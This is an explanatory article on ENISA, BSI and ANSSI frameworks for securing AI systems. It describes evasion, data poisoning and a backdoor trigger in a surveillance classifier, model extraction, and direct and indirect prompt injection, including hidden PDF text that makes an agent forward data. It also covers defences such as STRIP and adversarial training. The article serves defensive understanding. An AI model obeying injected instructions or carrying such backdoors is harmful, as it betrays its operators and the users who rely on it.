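# European cybersecurity agencies' frameworks for AI: ENISA, BSI, ANSSI and other national bodies

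## The agencies and the terms they use

Since 2020, public cybersecurity agencies in Europe have published guidance on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack. It includes catalogues of threats and recommended practices, criteria for auditors, and rules for system design. Most of it comes from the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI). Dutch and British agencies have also contributed. The agencies write for people who build, buy, operate or audit AI systems, few of whom have a direct legal duty to follow the advice.

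ENISA dates from 2004 and advises EU institutions and member states. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave it a permanent mandate, according to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*. Its tasks include helping countries and companies apply EU cybersecurity law and supporting the certification of products and services. It answers to a management board with one seat for each member state and two for the Commission. ENISA cannot fine a company or order changes to an AI product.

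BSI is a federal authority under Germany's interior ministry. ANSSI belongs to the office of the Secretary-General for Defence and National Security, who works for the French prime minister. Unlike ENISA, both have some regulatory powers, for instance over operators of critical infrastructure, but they did not issue their AI papers under those powers. The papers are recommendations, except for BSI's audit catalogue, which contains criteria that a company can choose to have an auditor check.

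The agencies also work on each other's texts. A BSI official and a member of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sat on the working group behind ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), the earliest of the major reports. Agreement between two agencies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people may have worked on both documents.

### How advice comes to bind

According to its legal notice, ENISA's 2020 report is for information only, is not a legal act, and "does not necessarily represent state-of the-art". A document like this can still constrain a company in several ways.

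Agency guidance can matter under laws that require adequate security without defining it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, makes security a precondition for handling personal data. On ENISA's reading, a company without appropriate measures is processing the data unlawfully. A national agency's published recommendations are an obvious place to look when deciding what "appropriate" means for an AI system, but they are only evidence. Given the legal notice, a company could hardly claim that following an ENISA report settles the matter. ENISA also saw the legal duty as a way to make it harder for companies to postpone security spending, which they tend to do when they treat security purely as an economic risk, because incidents seem unlikely.

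Audit is a more forceful route because legislation can require it. BSI's C5 catalogue, a set of security criteria for cloud services in general, was initially voluntary. Since July 2024, German social law has required a C5 attestation for cloud services that process health data on behalf of hospitals, doctors and insurers. BSI's audit catalogue for AI services builds on C5.

If a ministry copies ANSSI's recommendations into a tender, the contract requires the winning bidder to implement them, and the bidder will probably demand some of them from its own suppliers. The supply chain can be long. In written answers to a committee of the German parliament, BSI (2023) pointed out that proving the security of one cloud-based AI product requires evidence from the providers of its hardware, software, platform, development framework, data and AI services.

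On technical standards, BSI told the same committee that suitable test criteria, methods and tools for AI were still missing. It said it was developing them with partners and wanted them included in the international standards to which the draft EU AI Act referred. A company that meets a standard referred to in a law can more easily show that it complies with that law. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, have also raised demand for guidance in general. ENISA analysed existing standards in anticipation of the AI Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*.

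### ENISA's mandate under revision

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a "Cybersecurity Act 2" to replace the 2019 law. ENISA would issue early alerts about threats, run services for managing software vulnerabilities and take a larger role in certification. The European Parliament's paper *Cybersecurity Act 2* puts the agency's budget at an average of €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, 81.5% above its 2025 level.

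These tasks are largely operational, and none of them would make ENISA's AI reports binding. The certification rules could matter more. Certification would stay voluntary, but a company that certified its overall security would be presumed to comply with NIS2, the EU directive on the security of essential services, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission proposes revised Cybersecurity Act to bolster EU cyber resilience*.

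The proposal is still a draft. Member states broadly welcomed it, but the Council of the European Union's progress report of 22 May, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists many doubts. Governments wanted to know more about the early alerts, a planned ransomware helpdesk and the fees that would help fund the agency. Several questioned a requirement that each country lend ENISA two national experts. The file then passed from the Cypriot to the Irish presidency of the Council.

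The text was still changing in early December. Governments dropped a clause that would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, according to Politico reporting cited in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026). In April, Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* that Parliament's industry committee was provisionally due to vote in January 2027 and the full chamber in March. ENISA therefore continues to work under the 2019 Act and seems unlikely to get a new mandate before spring 2027.

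### Three relations between AI and cybersecurity

ENISA distinguished three relationships between AI and cybersecurity. "Cybersecurity for AI" means protecting an AI system's data, its models and the computers it runs on. ENISA included robustness here, so the term also covers systems that fail because their surroundings changed naturally, without an attack. "AI to support cybersecurity" means using AI as a defensive tool, for example to analyse malware or scan email. "Malicious use of AI" means its use by criminals and other attackers to crack passwords, write deceptive messages or run fake social media accounts.

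France's ANSSI makes nearly the same division in *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, which distinguishes the cybersecurity of AI, cybersecurity through AI, and cybersecurity in the face of AI.

The categories overlap slightly, so they are more useful for describing the purpose of work than for classifying incidents. ENISA's "malicious use" includes attacks on AI systems, which cybersecurity for AI is supposed to prevent. An AI email scanner is a defensive tool that also needs protection, because an attacker who can fool it has a way in.

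The frameworks described here are for securing AI systems themselves, which is a narrower subject than the use of AI by attackers and defenders. Much of the public discussion in 2026 has been about that use. A Commission action plan, covered on 7 July in EUbusiness' *EU to harness artificial intelligence to strengthen cybersecurity* (2026), aims to counter automated attacks and promote the use of AI to prevent them, according to Telecompaper's *EU rolls out AI cybersecurity action plan*. In November, ENISA warned that AI was industrialising cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a weakness, Euronews reported in *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

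### Security terms in one example

A company might give its staff an AI office assistant that combines a language model with a tool for searching the company's internal documents. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. When an employee asks how much they may spend on a hotel, the search tool finds the relevant passages. The software adds them to the question and some standing instructions, and the model writes an answer from the combined text.

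An asset is anything of value that needs protection. The internal documents, the model, the standing instructions and the tools the developers used are all assets. ENISA drew a wider notion of asset from the GDPR, under which security also protects people's ability to exercise their rights. If the assistant discloses a medical note, it harms the employee the note is about, regardless of the note's value to the company.

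A threat is a possible event or action that would harm an asset. For example, if the documents include salary records, one threat is that an employee asks the assistant what a colleague earns and gets an answer.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat do harm. Here, the search tool might log in with a single account that can open every folder, whoever is asking. The assistant could then reveal the contents of the salary folder to people who aren't allowed to open it.

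A security control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk. The developers could make the search tool use the permissions of the person asking, which is a technical control. The company could forbid staff to store salary records where the assistant can search, which is an organisational control that depends on people remembering the rule.

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The GDPR also uses both, and requires stronger measures as the risk rises. The search account with unrestricted access would pose a modest risk in a firm that already publishes everyone's pay internally, but the same vulnerability would pose a grave risk in a hospital, where the account could open patient files. The agencies therefore keep asking for a risk assessment of each system rather than only issuing one list of fixes for everyone.

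Security specialists traditionally describe harm in terms of three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information is not disclosed without authorisation, and the salary answer breaches it. Integrity means that information is not changed without authorisation. Somebody who secretly edits the travel policy, so that the assistant quotes the wrong hotel limit, breaches integrity. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. An outsider who floods the assistant with long requests until staff can no longer use it breaches availability.

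Language models commonly produce false output, often called hallucination, which does not fit neatly under any of these properties. For example, the assistant may invent a hotel limit. BSI listed hallucination among the risks of generative AI alongside deliberate attacks. It harms the user much as a breach of integrity would, but there is no intruder to keep out or unauthorised change to undo.

A threat taxonomy sorts threats into named categories. The AI lifecycle is the series of stages from a system's conception and data collection to its operation and retirement. Agencies can use it to link a threat to the stage at which it arises.

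### Attacks on AI systems

AI systems have all the usual weaknesses of computer systems, including flaws like the search account with too much access. The attacks below exploit how models learn from data and respond to input, so ordinary controls such as passwords and encryption only partly protect against them.

Evasion alters a model's input at run time so that its output is wrong. Suppose the office assistant has a small second model that filters out requests for personal data. An employee might misspell such a request or split up its words until the filter no longer recognises it. The attack is hard to notice because the filter itself is unchanged and still handles normal requests correctly.

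Poisoning alters training data or the model itself to change the model's behaviour. If the company retrained its assistant every month on the answers that staff rated as helpful, a few employees could teach it a wrong answer about overtime by repeatedly approving it. BSI mentioned both training data and feedback data as routes for such attacks. Editing the overtime policy in the document folder would mislead staff just as effectively without changing the model. Restoring the file would fix that problem, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

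Other attacks extract data or models. If the company trained its assistant on old personnel emails, a persistent user may be able to get it to reproduce passages it has memorised. An attacker can also try to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which could reveal that the person was a patient if the data came from a clinic. To copy a model, an attacker sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. The attacker never accesses the original model file, and each question may look innocent.

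Prompt injection places instructions in a language model's input to make it depart from its operator's intent. In a direct attack, the user types the instructions, as when an employee orders an assistant to ignore its rule on salaries. In an indirect attack, the instructions are in content the model reads, such as a web page or email. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction to recommend its products in white text in a PDF, which would affect the assistant's answer when an honest employee later asks it to compare offers. These attacks are possible because the model receives instructions and documents as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. BSI described indirect prompt injections as "hidden" inputs with manipulative intent and grouped them with adversarial attacks, its term for manipulated inputs used for evasion. Other schemes put them in a separate category.

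An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. If the company lets its assistant send email and change files, the white text in the PDF could make it forward a rival's offer to the supplier, perhaps before anybody has read anything. Without those abilities, the same weakness would only produce a bad answer. Using an agent therefore changes both the likelihood and the severity that a risk assessment has to estimate.

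### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

The list gives the main publications. ANSSI's web page dates its risk analysis to February 2024, which appears to be an error for 2025.

- December 2020: ENISA, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*
- February 2021: BSI, *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue* (AIC4)
- February 2021: ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, report on AI in autonomous driving
- December 2021: ENISA, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*
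- February 2023: Dutch intelligence service AIVD, *AI systems: develop them securely*
- March 2023: ENISA, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*
- May 2023: BSI, *Large AI Language Models*
- June 2023: ENISA, Framework for AI Good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP), with case studies on electricity and medical imaging
- November 2023: Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*
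- Spring 2024: BSI, *Generative AI Models*
- April 2024: ANSSI, *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (English edition September 2024)
- Autumn 2024: ANSSI and BSI, *AI Coding Assistants*
- January 2025: British government, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*
- February 2025: ANSSI and partners, *Building Trust in AI through a Cyber Risk-Based Approach*
- August 2025: BSI and ANSSI, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*
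- May 2026: ANSSI and international partners, *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Artificial Intelligence*

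## ENISA's map of AI assets and threats

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (December 2020) consists mainly of two long lists, one of the assets worth protecting in an AI system and one of the threats to them. ENISA and its working group compiled both from specifications, white papers and research literature, and did not try to evaluate the assumptions in those sources. The lists therefore reflect what specialists considered possible in 2020, and contain no estimates of how often any threat occurs.

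The report mostly covers machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It leaves out threats specific to one sector, such as medicine or transport. It covers cloud services, communication networks and sensors only briefly, and ENISA refers readers to its other reports on those.

### The five steps

An organisation using ENISA's method first sets objectives, which are the security properties its system should have. It then surveys the system's components, how they interact and which outside systems they depend on. Next it identifies the assets that need protection, then the threats that would stop those assets from meeting the objectives. In the fifth step it looks for vulnerabilities, usually by checking whether known attacks would work on the system.

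ENISA identified threats by asking how each asset or group of assets could fail. The threats therefore include accidents as well as attacks, since data can be wrong even if no one has tampered with them.

ENISA carried out the first four steps for AI systems in general and left most of the fifth to later work, since vulnerabilities depend on the particular system. Under ISO 27005, the risk management standard that ENISA cited, a threat is a risk only if the system is vulnerable to it, so a company can't tell from the report which threats are risks to its own system. The report also has no catalogue of countermeasures, but ENISA published one a year later in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*.

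### The twelve lifecycle stages

One of ENISA's examples of an attack involves a surveillance camera connected to an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. ENISA did not describe the system in detail, but it presumably raises an alarm when somebody walks past with a gun, unless that person is a police officer. Its development would go through ENISA's twelve lifecycle stages roughly like this:

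1. Business goal definition: the operator decides what the camera should detect and how to measure success.
2. Data ingestion: engineers collect images.
3. Data exploration: they examine what they have and look for gaps.
4. Data pre-processing: they clean and label the images, convert them to numbers and perhaps add rotated or blurred copies to enlarge the set.
5. Feature selection: they keep the parts of the data that seem most useful to the model.
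6. Model selection or building: they choose a type of model and a way of training it.
7. Model training: an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters until its answers come close to the labels.
8. Model tuning: developers adjust the settings that the model cannot learn from data, known as hyper-parameters.
9. Transfer learning: they take a model that somebody else has trained and train it further, which helps when they have few images of their own.
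10. Model deployment: they connect the finished model to the camera.
11. Model maintenance: they monitor the results and retrain the model when the world changes, for instance when the police get new uniforms.
12. Business understanding: the operator estimates before deployment whether the system is worth having, and checks afterwards.

The order of the stages is loose. ENISA acknowledged that tuning usually happens during training and that transfer learning is often just a starting point for it. More seriously, two stages are missing. ENISA mentioned disposal when it introduced the lifecycle, but none of the twelve stages covers it, although a discarded disk of training images still needs protection. There is also no stage for inference, when the system classifies images from the camera. Evasion attacks take place during inference.

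ENISA also assumed in a footnote that the sources of the data were already secure, even though its own list of threats includes compromised data brokers.

### Six categories of assets

An annex defines 72 assets and assigns each to one or more lifecycle stages.

| Category | Number of assets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, labelled data, training data |
| Models | 11 | Training algorithms, model parameters, the trained model |
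| Actors | 8 | Data scientists, cloud providers, end users |
| Processes | 13 | Data labelling, data storage, model tuning |
| Environment and tools | 16 | Software libraries, processors, communication networks |
| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, data governance policies, test cases |

ENISA made the list broad because it wanted organisations to give every asset an owner, who could then be assigned the security measures that apply to it. If the list covered only data and models, nobody would be responsible for, say, the access controls that determine who may add images to the training set.

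The actors category is confusing because it mixes parties who need protection with parties who may do harm. In its entry for cloud providers, ENISA mostly described the weaknesses they introduce, such as data breaches and insecure interfaces. In one entry on misclassification, it listed actors as "affected" assets because cloud and model providers have access to models and data, but that access makes them possible culprits rather than affected parties.

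### Eight categories of threats

ENISA considered several groups that might attack an AI system: cybercriminals, company insiders, states, terrorists, hacktivists, business competitors and "script kiddies" (unskilled people who use attack programs written by others). Criminals might break into a chatbot to steal credit card details, for example, and terrorists might hack driverless cars to use them as weapons. Insiders include employees who corrupt a dataset by accident. ENISA did not rank the groups by likelihood, and its table of threats has no column showing which groups might carry out each threat.

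ENISA reused the categories of its general taxonomy for information technology to classify the threats, so floods and power cuts appear alongside attacks that apply only to machine learning.

| Category | What it covers | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity and abuse | Deliberate attempts to steal, alter or destroy | 39 | Data poisoning |
| Unintentional damage | Harm that people cause by accident | 19 | Misconfiguring the system |
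| Failures or malfunctions | Hardware, software or procedures that do not work properly | 15 | Too little computing power |
| Legal | Legal or contractual trouble with other parties | 9 | A supplier's breach of contract |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | Listening in on communications or seizing control of them | 5 | Theft of data in transit |
| Physical attacks | Damage or unauthorised access to equipment | 5 | Destroying servers |
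| Outages | Unexpected loss of a service | 2 | A network failure |
| Disasters | Natural catastrophes and environmental conditions | 2 | An earthquake |

Each threat entry gives a description, the potential impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the categories of asset affected. A separate annex maps the threats to the lifecycle stages.

ENISA put the number of threats at 74, slightly more than the 72 different names in its table. The table has 96 entries because 21 of those names appear in more than one category.

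In the column for affected assets, ENISA uses only the six broad categories, although its asset list has 72 headings. An entry may therefore refer to "data" without distinguishing raw images from the validation set. A company that has listed its assets under all 72 headings must work out for itself which threats apply to each.

### Deriving effects on safety, robustness and other properties

ENISA added three more traditional security properties to confidentiality, integrity and availability: authenticity, authorisation and non-repudiation, which means that people cannot deny what they did. It also added seven properties, including robustness, safety and explainability, from the work of the European Commission's expert group on AI. ENISA gave rules for deriving how threats affect these ten additional properties, instead of rating every threat against them.

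| Property | May suffer when a threat affects |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Integrity |
| Non-repudiation | Integrity |
| Accountability | Integrity |
| Authorisation | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Robustness | Availability and integrity |
| Trustworthiness | Integrity, confidentiality and availability |
| Safety | Integrity or availability |
| Transparency | Confidentiality, integrity or availability |
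| Explainability | Confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Personal data protection | Confidentiality, integrity or availability |

ENISA used "and" in some rules and "or" in others without explaining whether it intended a difference in meaning. If "and" means that all the listed losses must occur, a loss of integrity alone affects seven of the ten properties, a loss of availability alone affects four, and a loss of confidentiality alone affects three. If any one of the listed losses is enough, the numbers rise to ten, six and five respectively.

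The rules are not very useful for distinguishing threats. Around 60 of the 96 entries list integrity, so most threats affect most properties. Transparency, explainability and data protection don't help, because every threat in the table affects all three. The rules also don't indicate severity, so a brief network failure and the destruction of a data centre get the same result because both reduce availability.

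ENISA's rules produce some odd results. Under them, a loss of confidentiality may also reduce explainability, but when a thief copies a model, the original is unchanged and its owner can explain its decisions as well as before. The rules also don't connect a loss of confidentiality with safety, although a thief can use the stolen copy to rehearse an evasion attack that later hurts somebody.

The rules still have some use as a reminder. An engineer who thinks of corrupted training data as a quality problem may not have considered that it could injure someone. For anything more precise, the team has to analyze the particular system, as it would without the rules.

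### The backdoored camera

In ENISA's surveillance example, an attacker corrupts the training data by adding an image with a certain pattern of pixels and the label "policeman". The classifier learns to associate the pattern with the police. After deployment, the attacker walks past the camera holding a gun and wearing a T-shirt with that pattern, and no alarm goes off. Security specialists call this a backdoor, because the classifier behaves normally until the pattern appears.

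Under ENISA's method, the operator would begin with the objective that no outsider can change what the classifier recognises, which mainly concerns integrity. The operator would then survey the assets on the images' path from their source through labelling and training to the camera, including the labelled data, the training data, the labelling process and the trained model. ENISA assigned labelled data to pre-processing, and training data to model selection, model training and transfer learning. The operator therefore knows which stages to examine and can make the people working there responsible.

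In the fourth step, the operator would find "backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets" under nefarious activity. ENISA listed integrity as its only impact and data as its only affected asset.

On a strict reading of the derivation rules, robustness and trustworthiness remain intact because only integrity suffers, even though the camera ignores an armed intruder. ENISA is unlikely to have meant that. On a looser reading, all ten properties may suffer, which tells the operator very little.

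The most practical question, how the image got into the training set, belongs to the fifth step. A supplier may have sold a contaminated collection, an upload folder may have had no password, or somebody may have bribed an image labeler. Each possibility needs a different remedy, and ENISA's example doesn't specify one.

Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem either. ENISA noted in its description of test cases that good overall performance can hide poor performance on particular types of input. Testers would conclude that the camera works if they never showed it that T-shirt.

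### Problems in the list of threats

The camera attack also fits ENISA's entry for data poisoning, which covers inserting wrong data into a training or validation set. ENISA lists the impacts as integrity and availability, and the affected assets as processes, environment and tools, and models. The list of assets omits data, which is almost certainly an oversight.

In practice, two analysts could both correctly classify the T-shirt attack, one under each of these entries, and list no affected assets in common. A team that searched the table for threats to its data would miss data poisoning, probably the best-known threat of that kind.

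Evasion has at least four overlapping entries: "adversarial examples", "misclassification based on adversarial examples", "transferability of adversarial attacks" and "white-box, targeted or non-targeted". They differ partly in viewpoint. Transferability, for instance, means that an input designed to fool one model may fool another, which is a property of an attack more than a separate threat. "White-box" normally means that the attacker knows the model's inner workings, but ENISA's description covers only whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer.

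ENISA's table uses "elevation of privilege" in an unusual sense, for exploiting a model to discover its parameters or to find out whether certain data were in its training set. These are attacks on confidentiality and need not give the attacker any new rights. In computer security, the term normally means gaining more rights than one is supposed to have, as when an ordinary user becomes an administrator. It is one of the six threat types in STRIDE, which ENISA itself called one of the most prominent methods for analysing threats. The normal kind appears under "access control list manipulation", where nested user groups give an untrusted source more access than anyone intended.

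ENISA listed some threats in several categories because they can happen both by accident and on purpose. This makes sense because the remedies differ. Wrong labels damage a classifier whether a saboteur or a tired employee entered them, but sabotage calls for access restrictions and mistakes call for better checking.

Some of ENISA's threat entries are less convincing. For "label manipulation or weak labelling", ENISA listed availability and integrity as the impacts of an attack, availability alone for an accident, and confidentiality and integrity for a malfunction. It is hard to see how a labelling malfunction would breach confidentiality. The malfunction entry also repeats the description of the attack, including the adversaries who choose the most vulnerable labels. ENISA listed "corruption of data indexes" as a legal threat, but its description covers system crashes and denial-of-service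 attacks and doesn't mention the law.

A few of the threats ENISA lists have little to do with security. "Compromising AI application viability" refers to a poor understanding of AI and of how to make a business from it. ENISA conceded that another, dependence on a single supplier, is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat.

These faults matter little to a team that uses the list to prompt discussion, since discussing the same attack four times only wastes a little time. But they make the list unsuitable for counting incidents or comparing the security of two systems, because the results would depend on which of several plausible entries each analyst picked.

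### AI in ENISA's annual threat reports

ENISA described its mapping of assets as ongoing work that would need time to mature, but it does not appear to have published a revised edition of the 2020 map. The map is most clearly out of date on language models, as it has no entry that covers prompt injection. The nearest is probably "adversarial examples", which ENISA defined by changes too small for the human eye to notice. That definition fits prompt injection poorly, because the injected instruction can be plain English in an email.

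Newer attacks on AI appear only briefly in ENISA's annual report on cyber threats of all kinds. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, analyses 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. Its section on AI takes up less than two pages and covers AI as a tool for attackers, as a lure and as a target.

Most of the section is about AI as a tool. Over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI to some extent, according to KnowBe4, a company that sells training against phishing. The executive summary broadens this to more than 80% of observed "social engineering activity worldwide", which also includes telephone fraud and other deception. Examples of AI as a lure include fake websites for popular products, such as DeepSeek's R1 model, that gave visitors malware.

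Among attacks that target AI, Boutemeur and colleagues reported poisoned models on hosting sites and malicious packages in the Python Package Index, a public store of code. They also described the "Rules File Backdoor", in which an attacker hides instructions in configuration files that coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read. The malicious packages fit the 2020 map well, because ENISA included an entry for tampered machine learning libraries that give attackers access to users' models and data. The backdoor is a form of indirect prompt injection and has no obvious place on the map.

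According to the same paper, public evidence suggests that people misuse AI tools more often than they attack AI systems directly, although researchers have demonstrated several ways of turning models to malicious purposes. The comparison is plausible but rests on incomplete data. Most of the incidents came from open sources, and the paper warns that espionage campaigns typically become public between six months and more than four years later. Poisoning may also be under-reported, because the victim of a successful backdoor sees nothing to report.

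By 2026 ENISA was focusing even more on AI as a tool for attackers. The next edition (ENISA, 2026) covers the calendar year 2025 and has chapters on cybercrime, state-linked groups, foreign information manipulation, hacktivism and vulnerabilities, but none devoted to attacks on AI systems. In the executive summary, ENISA observed that criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists had continued to integrate AI into their operations. In the announcement, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, it forecast that attackers will increasingly use emerging models.

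*Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the number of incidents rose to 8,257. The rise is weak evidence that attacks increased, because the first half of 2025 falls within both editions and the totals depend heavily on what ENISA can collect from public sources.

In July, ENISA (2026) published a paper on frontier AI with a similar emphasis. The organisations it consulted expected attackers to have working exploits before software makers released fixes, and feared that AI would make old systems even harder to protect.

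## From threats to controls in ENISA's 2021 report

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) drops the 2020 map's threats to supporting infrastructure, such as floods and power cuts, and concentrates on machine learning algorithms and the applications that use them. Instead of the map's 74 threats, it names six, with seven sub-threats, and links each to vulnerabilities. It then links the vulnerabilities to 37 security controls.

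ENISA drew on more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security. According to ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group that commented on the drafts included people from Europol, the European Defence Agency and universities. Like the map, the report is a synthesis of other people's work, and ENISA did not attack any systems or test any of the controls itself.

### The grid of algorithms

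ENISA first sorted common algorithms by how they learn and what type of data they use. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, which can be a category (classification) or a number (regression). In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in unlabelled data, for instance by grouping similar records. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error from rewards. The data types are images, video, text, time series and structured data such as tables. The surveillance camera from the 2020 report would go under supervised classification of images.

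ENISA also recorded whether people can understand an algorithm's decisions and whether it gives a probability with each answer. It called the second property "accuracy", which is misleading because a model can give a wrong answer a probability of 95%. The property matters for security because an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell whether each small change to a picture lowers the model's confidence.

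The grid has some errors. ENISA counted 40 algorithms, but the annex has 42 entries. Two of them, gradient descent and Adam, are methods for training models rather than kinds of model. MobileNet, a family of networks best known for recognising images, is listed under clustering.

A bigger problem is that the grid gives a team little help in choosing controls for its algorithm. ENISA wanted it to provide a "logical link between threats and security controls", but only one sub-threat, label modification, is specific to a single type of learning. ENISA also concluded that its controls suit all algorithms, although some of the techniques for implementing them do not.

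### The six threats

| Threat | ENISA's definition, in short | Sub-threats |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The attacker looks for small changes to the input that cause large changes in the output | Using adversarial examples built with knowledge of the model |
| Oracle | The attacker explores a model by giving it a series of carefully crafted inputs and observing the outputs | None |
| Poisoning | The attacker alters data or the model to change the algorithm's behaviour in a chosen direction | Label modification |
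| Model or data disclosure | Some or all of the information about the model leaks | Data disclosure; model disclosure |
| Compromise of application components | An attacker compromises a component or development tool, such as an open-source library | None |
| Failure or malfunction | The application fails, for instance because of bad input or a handling error | Human error; denial of service; failure to report an incident |

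Denial of service here includes "sponge examples", inputs that an attacker designs to take the model as long as possible to process.

ENISA assigned the threats to a shorter lifecycle of ten stages. This lifecycle still has no stage for inference, so evasion and oracle attacks appear under monitoring. ENISA's definition of failure excludes cases where an algorithm is not accurate enough for real life, which is inconsistent with its listing "lack of consideration of real-life conditions" in training as a vulnerability.

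In an oracle attack, the attacker queries a model to copy it, to find out whether a particular record was in its training data (membership inference), or to reconstruct some of that data (inversion). The model's outputs can also help the attacker prepare an evasion or poisoning attack.

In a footnote, ENISA acknowledged that oracle attacks could count as a kind of disclosure, but it separated the two to cover the specifics of each and give both "a fair representation". The useful difference is how the information gets out. In an oracle attack, the attacker can use the model as a paying customer would, so requiring a password does not stop an attacker who has one. Disclosure also covers leaks through weak access control, staff mistakes and sharing data with a company that trains the model.

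The two threats overlap, however. ENISA's example of disclosure is a model whose outputs are so detailed that they reveal its configuration, which an attacker would presumably learn by querying it. Two controls, limiting the model's output and differential privacy, appear under both threats.

### Tracing poisoning to its remedies

ENISA listed eleven vulnerabilities for poisoning, plus one for label modification, and matched them with 13 of the 37 controls. An annex then gives examples of how to implement each control. These are some of the chains:

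| Vulnerability | Control | Example of implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Model easy to poison | Choose a more resilient design | Bagging, TRIM |
| Too little data for robustness | Enlarge the training dataset | Data augmentation (adding altered copies) |
| No detection of poisoned samples | Clean suspicious samples from the training data | RONI, human review |
| No control for poisoning | Check the model after evaluation | STRIP |
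| Unsafe data or models | Use reliable sources | Review the list of connections to external systems |
| Poor management of access rights | Give each role only the access it needs | Manage permissions, separate duties |

Bagging trains several models on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions, so a few bad examples influence only some of the models. TRIM leaves out the training points that fit the model worst. RONI rejects a sample if testing shows that adding it makes the model less accurate.

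Some of these methods would protect better than others against the T-shirt backdoor in the surveillance camera. RONI would probably accept the corrupted image, because the image makes the camera no worse at recognising ordinary people. ENISA noted that enlarging the dataset works better against attacks that reduce a model's general performance than against backdoors.

STRIP targets backdoors directly. It alters an input and measures how much the predictions vary. If the camera still outputs "policeman" however much the rest of the picture changes, the picture probably contains a trigger. But ENISA recommended STRIP for checking the model before deployment, when testers are unlikely to have a picture of the T-shirt. It also warned that the method can be very slow and may be infeasible for large datasets.

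The advice on sources is weaker still. ENISA rightly asked whether a project can trust contributors to a public image library enough to rely on their labels. Its example of implementation, reviewing an inventory of connections to outside systems, does not help answer that question.

Many of the vulnerabilities ENISA lists are just missing controls. "No detection of poisoned samples" leads to a control that detects them, and "model easy to poison" restates the threat. The list is a reasonable checklist, but a team cannot use it to judge how exposed its system is. In *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023) instead tied vulnerabilities to particular assets, such as a data source or a trained model. They argued that earlier taxonomies, including ENISA's, had not done this exhaustively.

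### The same chain for evasion

ENISA's example of evasion is an image projected onto a house that makes a driverless car brake suddenly. One vulnerability is a lack of training on such attacks. The matching control is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the model) to the training data with their correct labels. The annex names five versions of it. Another vulnerability is the failure to detect abnormal inputs, for which ENISA suggested adding a small network that learns to recognise adversarial examples.

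A team can also choose a more resilient design. ENISA's examples include defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the probabilities that a first one produces. Other controls include adding random noise to inputs and avoiding widely known models, which an attacker can study. An application could report only the predicted category, without its probability, to limit what an attacker learns from the outputs.

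### Where the controls come from

ENISA classed the controls as organisational, technical or specific to machine learning. For conventional controls, it took examples from ISO 27001/2, the international standards for managing information security, and SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For most of the other controls, it relied on research papers.

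| Group | Controls | Examples from ISO and NIST | Research papers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Specific to machine learning | 16 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Under the organisational controls, a company mostly treats a machine learning project like any other: it lists the project's assets, restricts access to them, documents the project and includes it in plans for handling incidents. ENISA was right to include these controls, though they are easy to dismiss as paperwork, because adversarial training is of little use if anybody in the company can replace the model file.

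The 16 specific controls are more general than their heading suggests. They include staff training and regular security reviews, for which ENISA used examples from ISO and NIST. For two others, ENISA cited papers without naming a technique. These are federated learning, which trains a model across several servers without moving the data between them, and choosing models to which attacks transfer less easily.

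The difference in origin matters because a company could hire an auditor to check its access rights against ISO 27001, but had no comparable way to check whether a neural network resisted evasion. ENISA acknowledged that the machine learning controls were "not validated in depth" and that nobody had standardised how to implement them. It called for benchmarks to compare the controls, and wanted them enforced so that companies would use the best-performing methods.

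### The price of a control

ENISA warned that controls often reduce a model's performance. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, can make the model much less useful. Controls that change inputs can also worsen the model's answers to honest users.

Explainability can also conflict with security, because a model whose decisions are easy to understand may be easier to fool. Yet the GDPR may require a company to explain an automated decision, and an explainable model makes a malfunction easier to investigate. Users and developers often want open models, and keeping a model secret may add little protection, since ENISA noted that attackers can often manage with minimal information.

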